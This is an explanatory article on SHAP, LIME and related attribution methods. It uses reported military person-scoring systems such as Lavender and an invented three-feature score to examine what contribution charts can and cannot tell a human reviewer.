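# Explaining a machine-made target score with a contribution chart: SHAP, LIME and gradient breakdowns, and whether they tell a reviewer why a person was scored

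## Target scores for people and the bar chart beside them

A target score is a number that a computer program gives a person to estimate how likely they are to belong to a group whose members a military may attack. A human reviewer looks at the score and accepts or rejects the person's nomination as a target. A contribution chart, which can appear beside the score, splits the number into parts, with one bar for each piece of information the program used or for each intelligence source behind that information. A reviewer might read from it that 45 of a person's 90 points come from contact with a known militant.

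Several methods can produce the bars. SHAP adds the pieces of information in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's scores for altered copies of one case. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a comparison case to the real one. These are general tools, and most of the models people use them on have nothing to do with war. Whether a reviewer can learn from the bars why a person got a score depends partly on the method and partly on what the reviewer means by "why".

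### From records to a score

A target score comes from a classifier, which is software that sorts cases into classes, here "member" and "not a member". Other software first reduces a man's file to features, which are single input values such as the number of phones he used in the past year or a yes or no for contact with someone on a list. The classifier receives only this row of numbers, so two men with identical rows get identical scores, whatever else an analyst could have learned about them.

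Training produces the rule that turns a row into a score. Developers feed a learning algorithm the rows of people whom analysts have already labelled as members, and it adjusts the weights in a formula until those people score high and others score low. If labelled members change phones more often than other people, the algorithm gives that feature a weight, even if nobody has decided that changing phones is suspicious. The labels matter as much as the features, because the formula will pick out whatever the labelled people have in common. If analysts label civil defence workers as members, it will give other civil defence workers high scores too.

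Armies keep lists of people they believe to be militants, but presumably have no list of people they have confirmed to be civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a technical and legal review of Israeli military tools, describes a method for training an algorithm without the second list, called positive unlabeled learning. The algorithm gets the suspected militants as positive cases and everyone else as unlabelled cases, and it searches the general population for people who share the suspects' traits. Some of the unlabelled people will be militants whom nobody has listed. The resulting score measures how closely a person resembles the people on the list.

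The system gives each person a score, often on a scale such as 1 to 100. A score of 90 can be read as a 90 percent chance of membership only if someone has checked that about nine in ten people who score 90 are members. The system nominates a person whose score reaches a threshold, which people choose and can change at any time without retraining the model. When they lower it, the system adds people who resemble the listed militants less than those it nominated before.

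### Lavender, as reported and as the army describes it

The best-known system for scoring people as targets is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI-generated targets. They said the system learned the traits of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets. The magazine does not name the officers, and Meyer (2024) noted in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify their account.

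It is less clear than most retellings suggest which features Lavender used to rate people. The usual examples, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book explains how to build a "target machine" with hundreds or thousands of features, but it never mentions Lavender. But *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, cites people familiar with the systems who attributed much the same features to Lavender, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequent changes of address and phone number, and being named in Hamas files.

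In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre said that his people rank the results and set the threshold. An officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, under constant pressure from above for more names. B. also said that when the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence personnel. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers, and that this made the system more likely to flag civilians with similar communication patterns.

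Nearly every account of Lavender repeats an error rate of 10 percent. According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war intelligence personnel checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had selected, and found it right in 90 percent of cases. The 10 percent is therefore a share of the people it flagged, not of everyone it scored, and it doesn't count the militants the system missed. The definition of "right" is a bigger concern than the sample size, since even 300 cases would be enough to estimate a rate of 90 percent to within three or four points. The article describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere it gives the same 10 percent as the share of targets who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. Affiliation is a much wider category than membership of the military wing, so the share of flagged people outside that wing could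 have been well above 10 percent.

The moving threshold makes the 10 percent figure even less reliable. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, and the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* uses similar reasoning to conclude that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. But the sample came from one moment, and 37,000 was the peak count. If officers lowered the threshold between the two, the added names were weaker matches and probably had a higher error rate than the sample.

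Accounts of the human check also vary. B. told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Dwoskin reports that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or its sister system for buildings, the Gospel, took from three minutes to five hours. Dwoskin also reports that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. These accounts could all be accurate, because practice may have differed between units and from week to week.

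The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the reporting. In its *Response as Sent to the Guardian*, it denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. A longer account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, says that a person's presence in the database can never be the sole ground for identifying him as a target (IDF, 2024). Under the procedures it describes, an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

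The flat denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. Human Rights Watch reports that the officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, and it believes the tool is either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The evidence that a classifier for rating people exists therefore includes an Israeli officer's own words as well as anonymous sources. The claims about how reviewers behaved are less well supported, because they rest only on the anonymous sources. The army's reply does little to rebut them, however, since it mostly describes what the rules require rather than what officers did in the autumn of 2023. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* fairly points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

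### American systems in 2026, and the missing chart

The main American platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, analyses data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes Pentagon officials who say that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, and that it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths and cites press reports that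 blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI; as of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 deaths and adds that the building was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early US military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. These accounts cover sites and totals, and none describes a score for individual people.

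None of these public accounts, Israeli or American, shows a contribution chart in a fielded targeting system. The closest is Dwoskin's report that an Israeli analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information that had led to it. That would show the analyst the records, but apparently not how much each one counted. Nobody told senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sourcing. Militaries keep their screens secret, so a chart may well be in use somewhere without any public record of it. Without a real example, this section uses an invented score.

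### The example score

The example score is made up, and its numbers come from no real system. It has three features, each of them either 0 or 1, and each feature comes from a source of its own:

- C is 1 if intercepted communications show contact with a listed person, meaning someone already on the army's list of militants.
- L is 1 if phone-location data show a pattern of movement like that of listed people.
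- P is 1 if a register of handsets shows that the person changes phones often.

The classifier combines them like this:

score = 10 + 20C + 10L + 50CP

The threshold is 60. Everyone starts with 10 points, contact adds 20, and the location pattern adds 10. The last term multiplies C by P, so it adds 50 points when both are 1 and nothing otherwise. Changing phones often is worth nothing on its own here and a great deal in someone who is also in contact with a listed person. Trained classifiers commonly contain interactions of this kind, usually in far messier form. With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible people:

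| Contact (C) | Location (L) | Phone changes (P) | Score | Reaches 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 80 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | yes |

The person under review is in the bottom row. He has all three features and scores 10 + 20 + 10 + 50 = 90, which is 30 points over the threshold. Beside the 90, a reviewer might see this:

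```
Starting score                  10   ##
Contact with a listed person   +45   #########
Frequent phone changes         +25   #####
Location pattern               +10   ##
                               ---
Target score                    90   (threshold 60)
```

The bars are Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates, and they compare the man with a person who has none of the three features. They add up exactly to the score. A reviewer in a hurry would probably conclude that the man's contacts make up half the case against him and his phones about a quarter, and that his movements hardly matter.

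### Three meanings of "why was this person scored?"

The reviewer may be asking what moved the model's output. That is a question about the formula, and the table shows the full answer for the example score. The man is over the threshold because he has both contact and phone changes. His score would fall to 20 if C were 0 and to 40 if P were 0, but it would still be 80 if L were 0. A contribution chart is meant to answer only this question, and even here it leaves out a lot of detail. The phone bar reads 25, but in the table changing P alone moves a score by either 0 or 50 points.

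More often, the reviewer probably wants to know what evidence about the man supports the score. The formula can't show this, because it takes each 0 and 1 as given. Suppose C is 1 because of calls from a phone that the man lent to his brother. The score is still 90 and the contact bar is still 45. +972 Magazine's sources describe similar mix-ups, involving operatives who gave their phones to a son or an older brother, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a handset that a militant once owned. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had changed hands. To find such a mistake, a reviewer has to check the underlying record and ask how anyone knows whose phone it was.

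An accurate record can also be poor evidence. Suppose that before a war 40 percent of militants change phones often, but only 4 percent of other men do. The habit is ten times as common among militants, so it helps an analyst distinguish the two groups. During the war, bombing and displacement lead people to lose, share and swap phones, and the figure rises to 50 percent in both groups. The habit no longer helps distinguish them, but a classifier trained on the pre-war records still adds 50 points for the pair, and the phone bar stays at 25. These numbers are invented, but one of the magazine's sources raised the same concern, saying, "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time."

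The remaining meaning of "why" is the legal basis, if any, for attacking this man. The IDF says its procedures allow strikes on people identified as members of an organised armed group and on people who directly participate in hostilities. A classifier predicts its training label, which may not match those categories. One officer who spoke to +972 Magazine wondered whether "Hamas operative" covered a person who helps the organisation without a salary, or a former member. If the labels include such people, a classifier could predict the labels perfectly and still not track the legal category. Human Rights Watch objects that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, while a suspicion score creates the opposite presumption, using criteria that an algorithm developed and that have no basis in those laws.

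Legal status can also change faster than any feature does. A fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is *hors de combat*, and nobody may attack him. The Lieber Institute points out that facial recognition feeding systems like Lavender can establish who a person is but cannot assess whether he is a civilian or *hors de combat*. Months of phone records have the same limitation, because they look the same the day after a surrender as the day before.

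Two more men could easily have the same values as the bottom row of the table. Both would score 90, and the chart beside each score would show 45, 25 and 10. One bought a second-hand phone from a militant, whose old calls set C to 1. An analyst who read his file properly would discard the contact record. The other belonged to the armed group but left two years ago, keeping his friends and his habit of changing phones. His records are all accurate, but the law may well regard him as a civilian again.

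## Computing the bars with Shapley values

The phone bar in the example chart is 25, although frequent phone changes add either 0 or 50 points to a score. The 25 is a Shapley value, the kind of average that SHAP computes or estimates.

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published the idea in 1953 as a way to divide a game's winnings among players who can earn more together than apart. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected worth to a group that forms at random. The players arrive one by one, every order is equally likely, and each player receives the average amount their arrival adds.

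When Shapley values are used to explain a classifier, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), traces this use to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who explained single predictions this way before SHAP existed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave SHAP its name and showed that six earlier explanation methods, including LIME, all express a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. Shapley values have since become the de facto standard for models that take a row of features as input, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026).

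### Adding the features in every order

The calculation needs a rule for what the model would output if it knew only some of the features. This rule is the value function. For the example score it is very simple: a feature that the method has not yet added counts as 0. The baseline is therefore a person with three zeros, who scores 10, and a different baseline would give different bars. Three features have six possible orders, and the eight scores in the earlier table are enough to fill in all of them:

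| Order of adding | Contact adds | Phone changes add | Location adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| contact, phones, location | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| contact, location, phones | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| location, contact, phones | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| location, phones, contact | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| phones, contact, location | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| phones, location, contact | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 45 | 25 | 10 |

Each row sums to 80, which is the man's 90 points minus the baseline's 10, so the averages do too. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Let d be the number of features, S a set of features that the method has already added (a "coalition", in the language of games), and v(S) the model's output when it knows only those. Then:

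```
bar for feature i = the sum, over every coalition S without i, of

    |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)!
    ---------------------  ×  [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ]
             d!
```

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The square bracket is the number of points feature i adds to the coalition S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. Contact adds 20 points to an empty coalition (a third of the orders), 20 to location alone (a sixth), 70 to phone changes alone (a sixth), and 70 to location and phone changes together (a third). The weighted sum is 45 points.

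### What the axioms mean for someone reading the chart

Many other rules would split 80 points three ways. Shapley argued that his is the only one with all four of the properties, or axioms, that Serrano (2007) sets out in plain terms in *Cooperative Games*.

Completeness, which economists call efficiency, means that the bars sum to the score minus the baseline score, so the chart accounts for every point of the difference. But it is a weak check on the individual bars, because different sets of bars can have the same sum. If a score is 80 points above the baseline, bars of 40, 30 and 10 satisfy completeness, and so do bars of 70, 0 and 10.

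Symmetry means that two features get equal bars if they add the same amount to every coalition. Equal bars don't show that they do, because two features can add different amounts to individual coalitions and still have the same average. Symmetry also concerns only how the model treats the features, so a reliable intercept and a rumour can get equal bars.

The dummy axiom gives a bar of zero to any feature that never changes the output. It is tempting to read this backwards and conclude that a feature with no bar played no part. Take a different invented classifier:

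score = 10 + 35C + 10L − 10P + 20CP

Frequent phone changes now lower a score by 10 on their own and raise it by 10 in someone with contact. The two effects cancel in the average, so the phone bar is zero. But a man with all three features scores 65, and without the phone changes he would score 55, below the threshold of 60. A reviewer who ignored the phone changes because they had no bar would overlook the record that put him on the list.

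Linearity, or additivity, means that if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its bars are the sums of their bars. This matters mostly to whoever computes the bars, because it lets them treat a large model piece by piece. A reader of the chart would hardly notice if it were missing. Serrano says it has the least normative content of the four properties and is included mainly for mathematical simplicity.

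The example score shows why these properties leave only one answer. Beyond the starting 10 points, its formula has three terms, 20C, 10L and 50CP, and each adds points only when all the features in it are present. Under the dummy axiom, features outside a term get nothing from it. Under completeness and symmetry, the features in a term share it equally, so contact and phone changes get 25 each from 50CP. Under linearity, each feature's bar is the sum of its shares, so contact gets 20 + 25 = 45. Any value function can be broken down into terms like these, although some may be negative, so the same steps determine the bars for any model.

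Serrano also describes a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young that reaches the Shapley value without linearity, so a sceptic who rejects that axiom still has a reason to use the Shapley value. Young instead required that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to each coalition. Lundberg and Lee build on Young's result and use a related property called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its bar must not shrink. This is a reasonable requirement for a chart, because if developers retrained the classifier to rely more heavily on phone changes and the phone bar got shorter, reviewers would draw the wrong conclusion about the new version.

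### The 50 points that contact and phone changes produce together

The location bar is easy to interpret because location adds 10 points to everyone who has it. The other two bars each include half of a 50-point joint effect between phone and contact. The phone bar's 25 points all come from that joint effect, while the contact bar's 45 points include 20 that contact adds on its own.

Shapley's 1967 paper has a farming version of the same problem. A landlord owns a field but does not work, and peasants can work but own no land. With a single peasant, the Shapley value gives each of them half of the crop, which seems fair because neither could have grown anything alone. A reviewer needs to know what happens if the phone record turns out to be wrong, which is a different problem from working out the phone register's fair share of the score.

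The chart cannot tell him. Suppose another classifier had no joint effect at all:

score = 10 + 45C + 10L + 25P

The man would again score 90, with bars of 45, 25 and 10. If someone found that the handset register had mixed him up with another man, his score under this formula would fall to 65, which is still over the threshold. Under the example score it would fall to 40, which is below it. The two charts are identical, so they don't show whether he would stay over the threshold without the phone record.

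Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, who developed SHAP, acknowledge in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) that one number per feature is simple but combines a feature's own effect with its joint effects. They propose SHAP interaction values, which separate the two. For the example score, these would be 20 for contact, 10 for location, 0 for phone changes, and 50 for contact and phone changes together. A fourth bar for the joint effect would fix this chart. Real classifiers are harder because 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and effects that need three or more features at once still get spread over smaller groups. Someone would have to decide which joint effects to show, but even the largest one or two would give a reviewer more information than the standard chart does.

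### Computing the bars for hundreds of features

Three features gave eight coalitions. Each further feature doubles the number, because every coalition can occur with or without it. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions and 20 have just over a million. At a thousandth of a second per model run, 20 features would take about 17 minutes, 30 would take 12 days and 40 would take 35 years. Comparing the person with a set of real records rather than one fixed baseline multiplies the work further. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features. The Unit 8200 commander's "target machine" would use hundreds or thousands.

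Lundberg and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast for every model. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that many such problems can still be solved in practice. Shapley values can be approximated well, and there is a fast exact method for one popular kind of model.

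The simplest approximation is to draw some orders at random and average the results. In the example score, the phone habit adds 50 points in half of the orders and nothing in the other half. An average over 100 random orders would typically miss the true value of 25 by about 2.5 points. Reducing that error to 0.25 points takes 10,000 orders.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually achieves similar accuracy with fewer model runs. It needs only the ability to run the model, so an outside auditor can use it on a classifier whose workings are secret. The program samples coalitions, records the model's output for each, and finds the additive formula that best fits those outputs. It requires the formula to match the model exactly at the baseline and for the full case. Among the other coalitions, it gives small and large ones more weight than medium-sized ones. With 20 features,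 a coalition of one has about 48,600 times the weight of a coalition of ten. This is mostly because there are 184,756 coalitions of ten and only 20 of one, but the coalitions of ten also have only about a fifth as much weight in total. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a fit over all coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values. A fit over a sample gives an estimate that can vary slightly between runs.

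For the example score, KernelSHAP fits the formula 10 + 45C + 10L + 25P, which is also the formula of the classifier without a joint effect. It is the best additive summary, but a poor one. Of the six coalitions between the baseline and the full case, it matches the example score on two and is off by 25 points on each of the other four. For a man with contact and the location pattern but no phone changes, it gives 65, which is over the threshold, while the actual score is 40.

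TreeSHAP is an exact shortcut that works only for models built from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about the features that ends in a number, called a leaf. The classifier adds up the numbers from hundreds or thousands of trees. The example score could come from two trees. The first tests location and adds 10 points for a yes. The second tests contact and, if the answer is yes, phone changes. Its leaves are worth 0 for no contact, 20 for contact alone and 70 for both. Because Shapley values are linear, a program can handle each tree separately and add the results. Location gets 10 from the first tree. In the second, contact adds 20 or 70 depending on the order in which the features are added, for an average of 45, and phone changes add 50 or 0, for an average of 25.

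TreeSHAP works down each tree once, tracking what proportion of all coalitions would end up at each leaf, rather than sending coalitions through one at a time. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives the running time as O(TLD²), so the work grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree, and the square of the depth. The formula does not include the number of features. In the 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues train a model of mortality risk with 79 features and 6,765 trees, each at most four questions deep. By that formula, computing the bars for one person takes about 1.7 million basic steps, while 79 features form about 6 × 10²³ coalitions.

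They also tested an older heuristic for trees that uses only one order, the order in which the tree splits on the features. For the second tree above, with the same all-zero baseline, this would give contact 20 and phone changes 50. A tree that split on phone changes first would give phone changes 0 and contact 70, even if it gave every person the same score as the second tree does. Averaging over all orders takes more work, but it keeps the bars from depending on how the software happened to build the tree.

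TreeSHAP's speed matters more to developers than to a reviewer. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that a sampling method would need almost two days of processor time to explain all 10,745 patient visits in their kidney disease data. That is about 16 seconds per visit, which is tolerable for one person's chart if a program prepares it in advance. Interaction values would have taken more than three years, so TreeSHAP's speed matters for those even in a single case.

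The newest option is a trained approximator, a second model that learns to predict the bars. Developers train it on many cases with the same weighted fit that KernelSHAP uses, and it then produces a chart in one pass, within milliseconds. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used approximators to compare eight versions of the Shapley value on credit, health, income and fraud data. The approximators agreed closely with KernelSHAP. Agreement was best in the version with an all-zero baseline, where both methods picked the same top feature about 90 percent of the time.

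That is good enough for comparing methods, but in a target review roughly one chart in ten would have the wrong feature at the top. The reviewer could not easily notice, because the design forces the predicted bars to sum to the right total even when individual bars are wrong.

### Which output the bars divide

The bars described so far divide the displayed score, but often the bars in a chart divide a different number. A classifier usually computes several numbers before it reaches a decision, and a program can compute Shapley values for any of them.

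Many classifiers add up evidence in log-odds. The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 2.2. A final step turns the log-odds into a probability. The screen may then show the probability times 100, or the person's rank in the population, and a threshold turns the displayed number into a yes or no. Sarpong and Commey, writing about models with several classes, explain the number before it is converted to a probability, which a reviewer looking at a score out of 100 would probably not guess.

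The next table divides four different outputs for the same man. The calculations assume that a score of 90 means a probability of 90 percent. For the rank, they assume that 60 percent of the population score 10, 80 percent score 20 or less, 90 percent score 30 or less, 96 percent score 40 or less, and 99 percent score 80 or less.

| Output | Contact | Phone changes | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed score, or probability | 56% | 31% | 13% |
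| Log-odds | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| Rank in the population | 65% | 7% | 28% |
| Yes or no at a threshold of 60 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The log-odds row differs from the first because equal steps in probability are unequal steps in log-odds. Location always adds 10 points, but going from 10 to 20 percent raises the log-odds by 0.81, while going from 30 to 40 percent raises them by 0.44. The difference is small here and grows when scores are close to 0 or 100. Someone could easily hide it by computing the bars in log-odds and scaling them to sum to 80 points, which would give 43.8, 22.6 and 13.6. The total would be correct, but the bars would not be the Shapley values of the score beside them.

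The phone bar nearly disappears when the output is a rank, because contact alone moves a person from the bottom 60 percent to the 90th percentile, leaving little room above. This could easily happen in practice, since the head of Unit 8200's data science centre said his people rank the results before they set the threshold.

When the output is a yes or no, phone changes count as much as contact, and location does not count at all. The calculation now works like a vote with a quota, and Serrano's parliamentary examples show the same effect. In a parliament of 100 seats, two parties have 46 seats each, a third has 5, and three have one each. Any two of the three largest parties can form a majority, so the party with 5 seats gets a third of the power, the same as each of the large parties, and the parties with one seat get none.

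The yes-or-no bars concern the event that brought the man to the reviewer's attention, but they depend on where the threshold is. If an officer lowers it from 60 to 40, contact plus either of the other features is enough to reach it, and the shares become 67, 17 and 17 percent, even though the model and the man's file are unchanged. The bars also don't show how far over the threshold he is. On balance, it seems better to divide the number that the screen displays and to state next to the bars which number that is.

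### What speaks in favour of SHAP

For a given model, output and value function, there is exactly one set of Shapley bars. If two analysts compute the bars exactly and their charts differ, either one of them has made a mistake or they have chosen a different model, output or value function. Few other ways of explaining a score offer this guarantee. It holds only once the value function is fixed, and Lundberg and Lee's theorem has the same condition.

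The bars also seem to match how people naturally divide credit, at least in simple cases. Lundberg and colleagues asked people to assign credit in 12 scenarios based on small models. Shapley methods agreed with the consensus in all of them, while the one-order heuristic for trees did not. This is only weak evidence that people can work out what a model does from a finished chart, as a reviewer has to.

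The best practical evidence for the bars comes from using them to find faults. In the same paper, Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of records to predict how long hospital procedures last, then ran it on the next three years as if the hospital had been using it. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but the bar for one of the rooms changed clearly when it happened. The bars also revealed a previously unknown fault, a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records that affected the general anaesthesia feature. A third chart showed that a feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had slowly gone from improving the predictions to worsening them as technology and staffing changed. In wartime, a target score's phone-change feature could become outdated in the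 same way.

These were real discoveries about a hospital's data, even though the deployment was simulated. But the bars that led to them divided the model's average error over many cases, rather than any single prediction. To compute that error, the researchers needed the right answers, which they had because the hospital had recorded how long every procedure took. An army seldom learns with that certainty whether a person it scored belonged to an armed group. It could use its analysts' judgements as the right answers, but if the analysts had wrongly labelled civil defence workers as members, a classifier that repeated the mistake would show no error for the bars to divide.

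## Choosing the comparison behind the bars

The example chart compares the man under review with someone who has a zero for all three features. Nothing in the Shapley formula requires that comparison. Suppose the analyst instead compares him with a man who also changes phones often, but who has no contact with a listed person and no location match. That man scores 10 as well, because phone changes add nothing without contact. The two comparisons give these bars:

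```
                               Compared with   Compared with a man
                               all zeros       who changes phones
Starting score                      10               10
Contact with a listed person       +45              +70
Frequent phone changes             +25                0
Location pattern                   +10              +10
                                   ---              ---
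Target score                        90               90
```

In the right-hand column both men have P = 1, so P never changes during the calculation and contact adds 70 points in every order. The classifier, the man's file, his score and the starting score are the same in both columns, but P's bar is now zero. Both columns are correct, and the zero means only that the two men have the same phone habits. A reviewer who saw just the right-hand chart might not check the handset register, even though an error there would bring the man's score down to 40.

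Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with a model that multiplies two features. When both features are 1 and the baseline is two zeros, each feature gets half a point. If the baseline instead sets the first feature to 1, the second feature gets the whole point.

More generally, a feature gets no bar when the man and the comparison person have the same value for it, however heavily the classifier relies on it. Researchers who explain image classifiers encountered this problem early. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines it in Integrated Gradients, where a common baseline was an all-black image. With that baseline, black pixels got no credit, even when they made up the object in the picture. Blurred images, random noise and the image farthest from the original also had drawbacks. Averaging over many baselines reduces the influence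 of any single one, but someone still has to choose which baselines to average.

In their medical example, which is closer to a score for people, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but a baseline of zero would give a patient with that reading no bar for blood sugar. A target classifier might similarly score adult men higher if they have no phone. With an all-zero baseline, such a man would get no bar for the number of phones he uses, even if that number were the main reason for his high score.

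Switching to another explanation method doesn't necessarily remove the comparison, because some methods have a baseline built in. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from methods that let the user choose the baseline, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It tests both kinds on a small chaotic system with known equations and concludes that they answer different questions, so neither approximates a single true explanation.

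### Candidate comparisons for a person score

An analyst could compare the man with an empty file, the average resident, people just under the threshold, or confirmed civilians. The table shows how each choice changes the bars.

| Comparison | Its score | Contact | Phone changes | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 10 | 45 | 25 | 10 |
| Average over all residents | 18.7 | 40 | 24 | 7.3 |
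| People just under the threshold | 40 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Civilians cleared after an investigation | 30 | 0 | 50 | 10 |

The all-zero baseline suits someone who wants to know what the man's recorded traits add to an empty file. It takes little computation and is easy to reproduce. With three yes-or-no features it describes an ordinary person, but with hundreds of features it may not match any real person. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that bars from an all-zero baseline did not match well with bars that used real records.

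Comparing the man with the average resident suits a reviewer who wants to know why he scores higher than most people. A program takes a background sample of real records, computes the man's bars against each person in it, and averages them. The table uses the invented population from the earlier calculation of ranks and assumes that a fifth of people change phones often, whether or not they have contact. So 64 percent of people have neither trait, 16 percent have phone changes only, 16 percent have contact only, and 4 percent have both. The man's contact bar is 45, 70, 0 and 0 against those four groups, and the average weighted by group size is 40.

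These bars depend on whose records are in the sample and when the army collected them. If war raises the share of people who change phones often from a fifth to a half, the phone bar falls from 24 to 15 and the contact bar rises from 40 to 46, with no change to the classifier or the man's file. This shift is useful because the reviewer can learn from it that the habit has become common. The choice of people matters as much. If the classifier uses sex as an input, the chart can show a bar for being a man when the sample includes women, but not when it includes only men.

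Comparing the man with people just under the threshold shows why he is on the list when somewhat similar people are not. In the example, nobody scores between 40 and 60, so the nearest people have contact and the location pattern but do not change phones often. Phone changes get a bar of 50 and the other two features get zero. A reviewer would therefore check the handset register first, but he could also ignore the contact record, even though the man would score only 20 without contact. The comparison group also changes with the threshold. If an officer lowers it to 40, the people just under it score 30, and location gets a bar of 10.

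Confirmed civilians seem the natural comparison, since the reviewer has to judge whether this man is a civilian. But without a list of them, analysts would find it easiest to use people they had investigated and cleared, who are likely to resemble suspects. The last row of the table shows the case where they are all relatives of militants, with contact and nothing else, so contact gets no bar. Analysts could avoid this by drawing residents at random and checking each one, but that would take far more work.

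If a screen has room for only one chart, the average over recent residents seems the best comparison. Some people in a broad sample will lack each of the man's traits, so no trait loses its bar just because one comparison person shares it. A second chart comparing him with people just under the threshold would be worth adding, because it shows what separates him from people the system did not nominate.

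### What "missing" means

To work out what the classifier would output from the man's contacts alone, a program has to fill in his other features. Even after a background sample has been chosen, there are two main rules for doing this.

The interventional value function fills in the missing features from any record in the sample, regardless of the man's known features. This breaks the correlations between features and can create impossible people. Suppose a classifier uses the number of phones a man had in the past year and whether he changed phones frequently. The program may combine this man's "yes" for frequent changes with another resident's single phone. The training data contained no such row, so the classifier's score for it may be close to arbitrary, but the program still uses that score to calculate the bars.

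The conditional value function uses only records that match the man's known features. That keeps the correlations, but it can give points to a feature that the classifier never reads. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, have a two-feature example of this. Scaled up to look like a target score, it is:

score = 80A

A second feature, B, always equals A in the data, but the classifier ignores it. Half the population has both features and half has neither, so the average score is 40. A man with both features scores 80, and the bars have to divide the difference of 40:

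| What the program knows about him | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| A only | 80 | 80 |
| B only | 40 | 80 |
| A and B | 80 | 80 |

The two rules differ only in the third row. The interventional rule ignores B when filling in A, so the output stays at 40. The conditional rule fills in A from the people in the sample who match him on B, all of whom have A, so the output is 80. Averaging over the two orders gives A 40 and B 0 under the interventional rule, and 20 each under the conditional rule.

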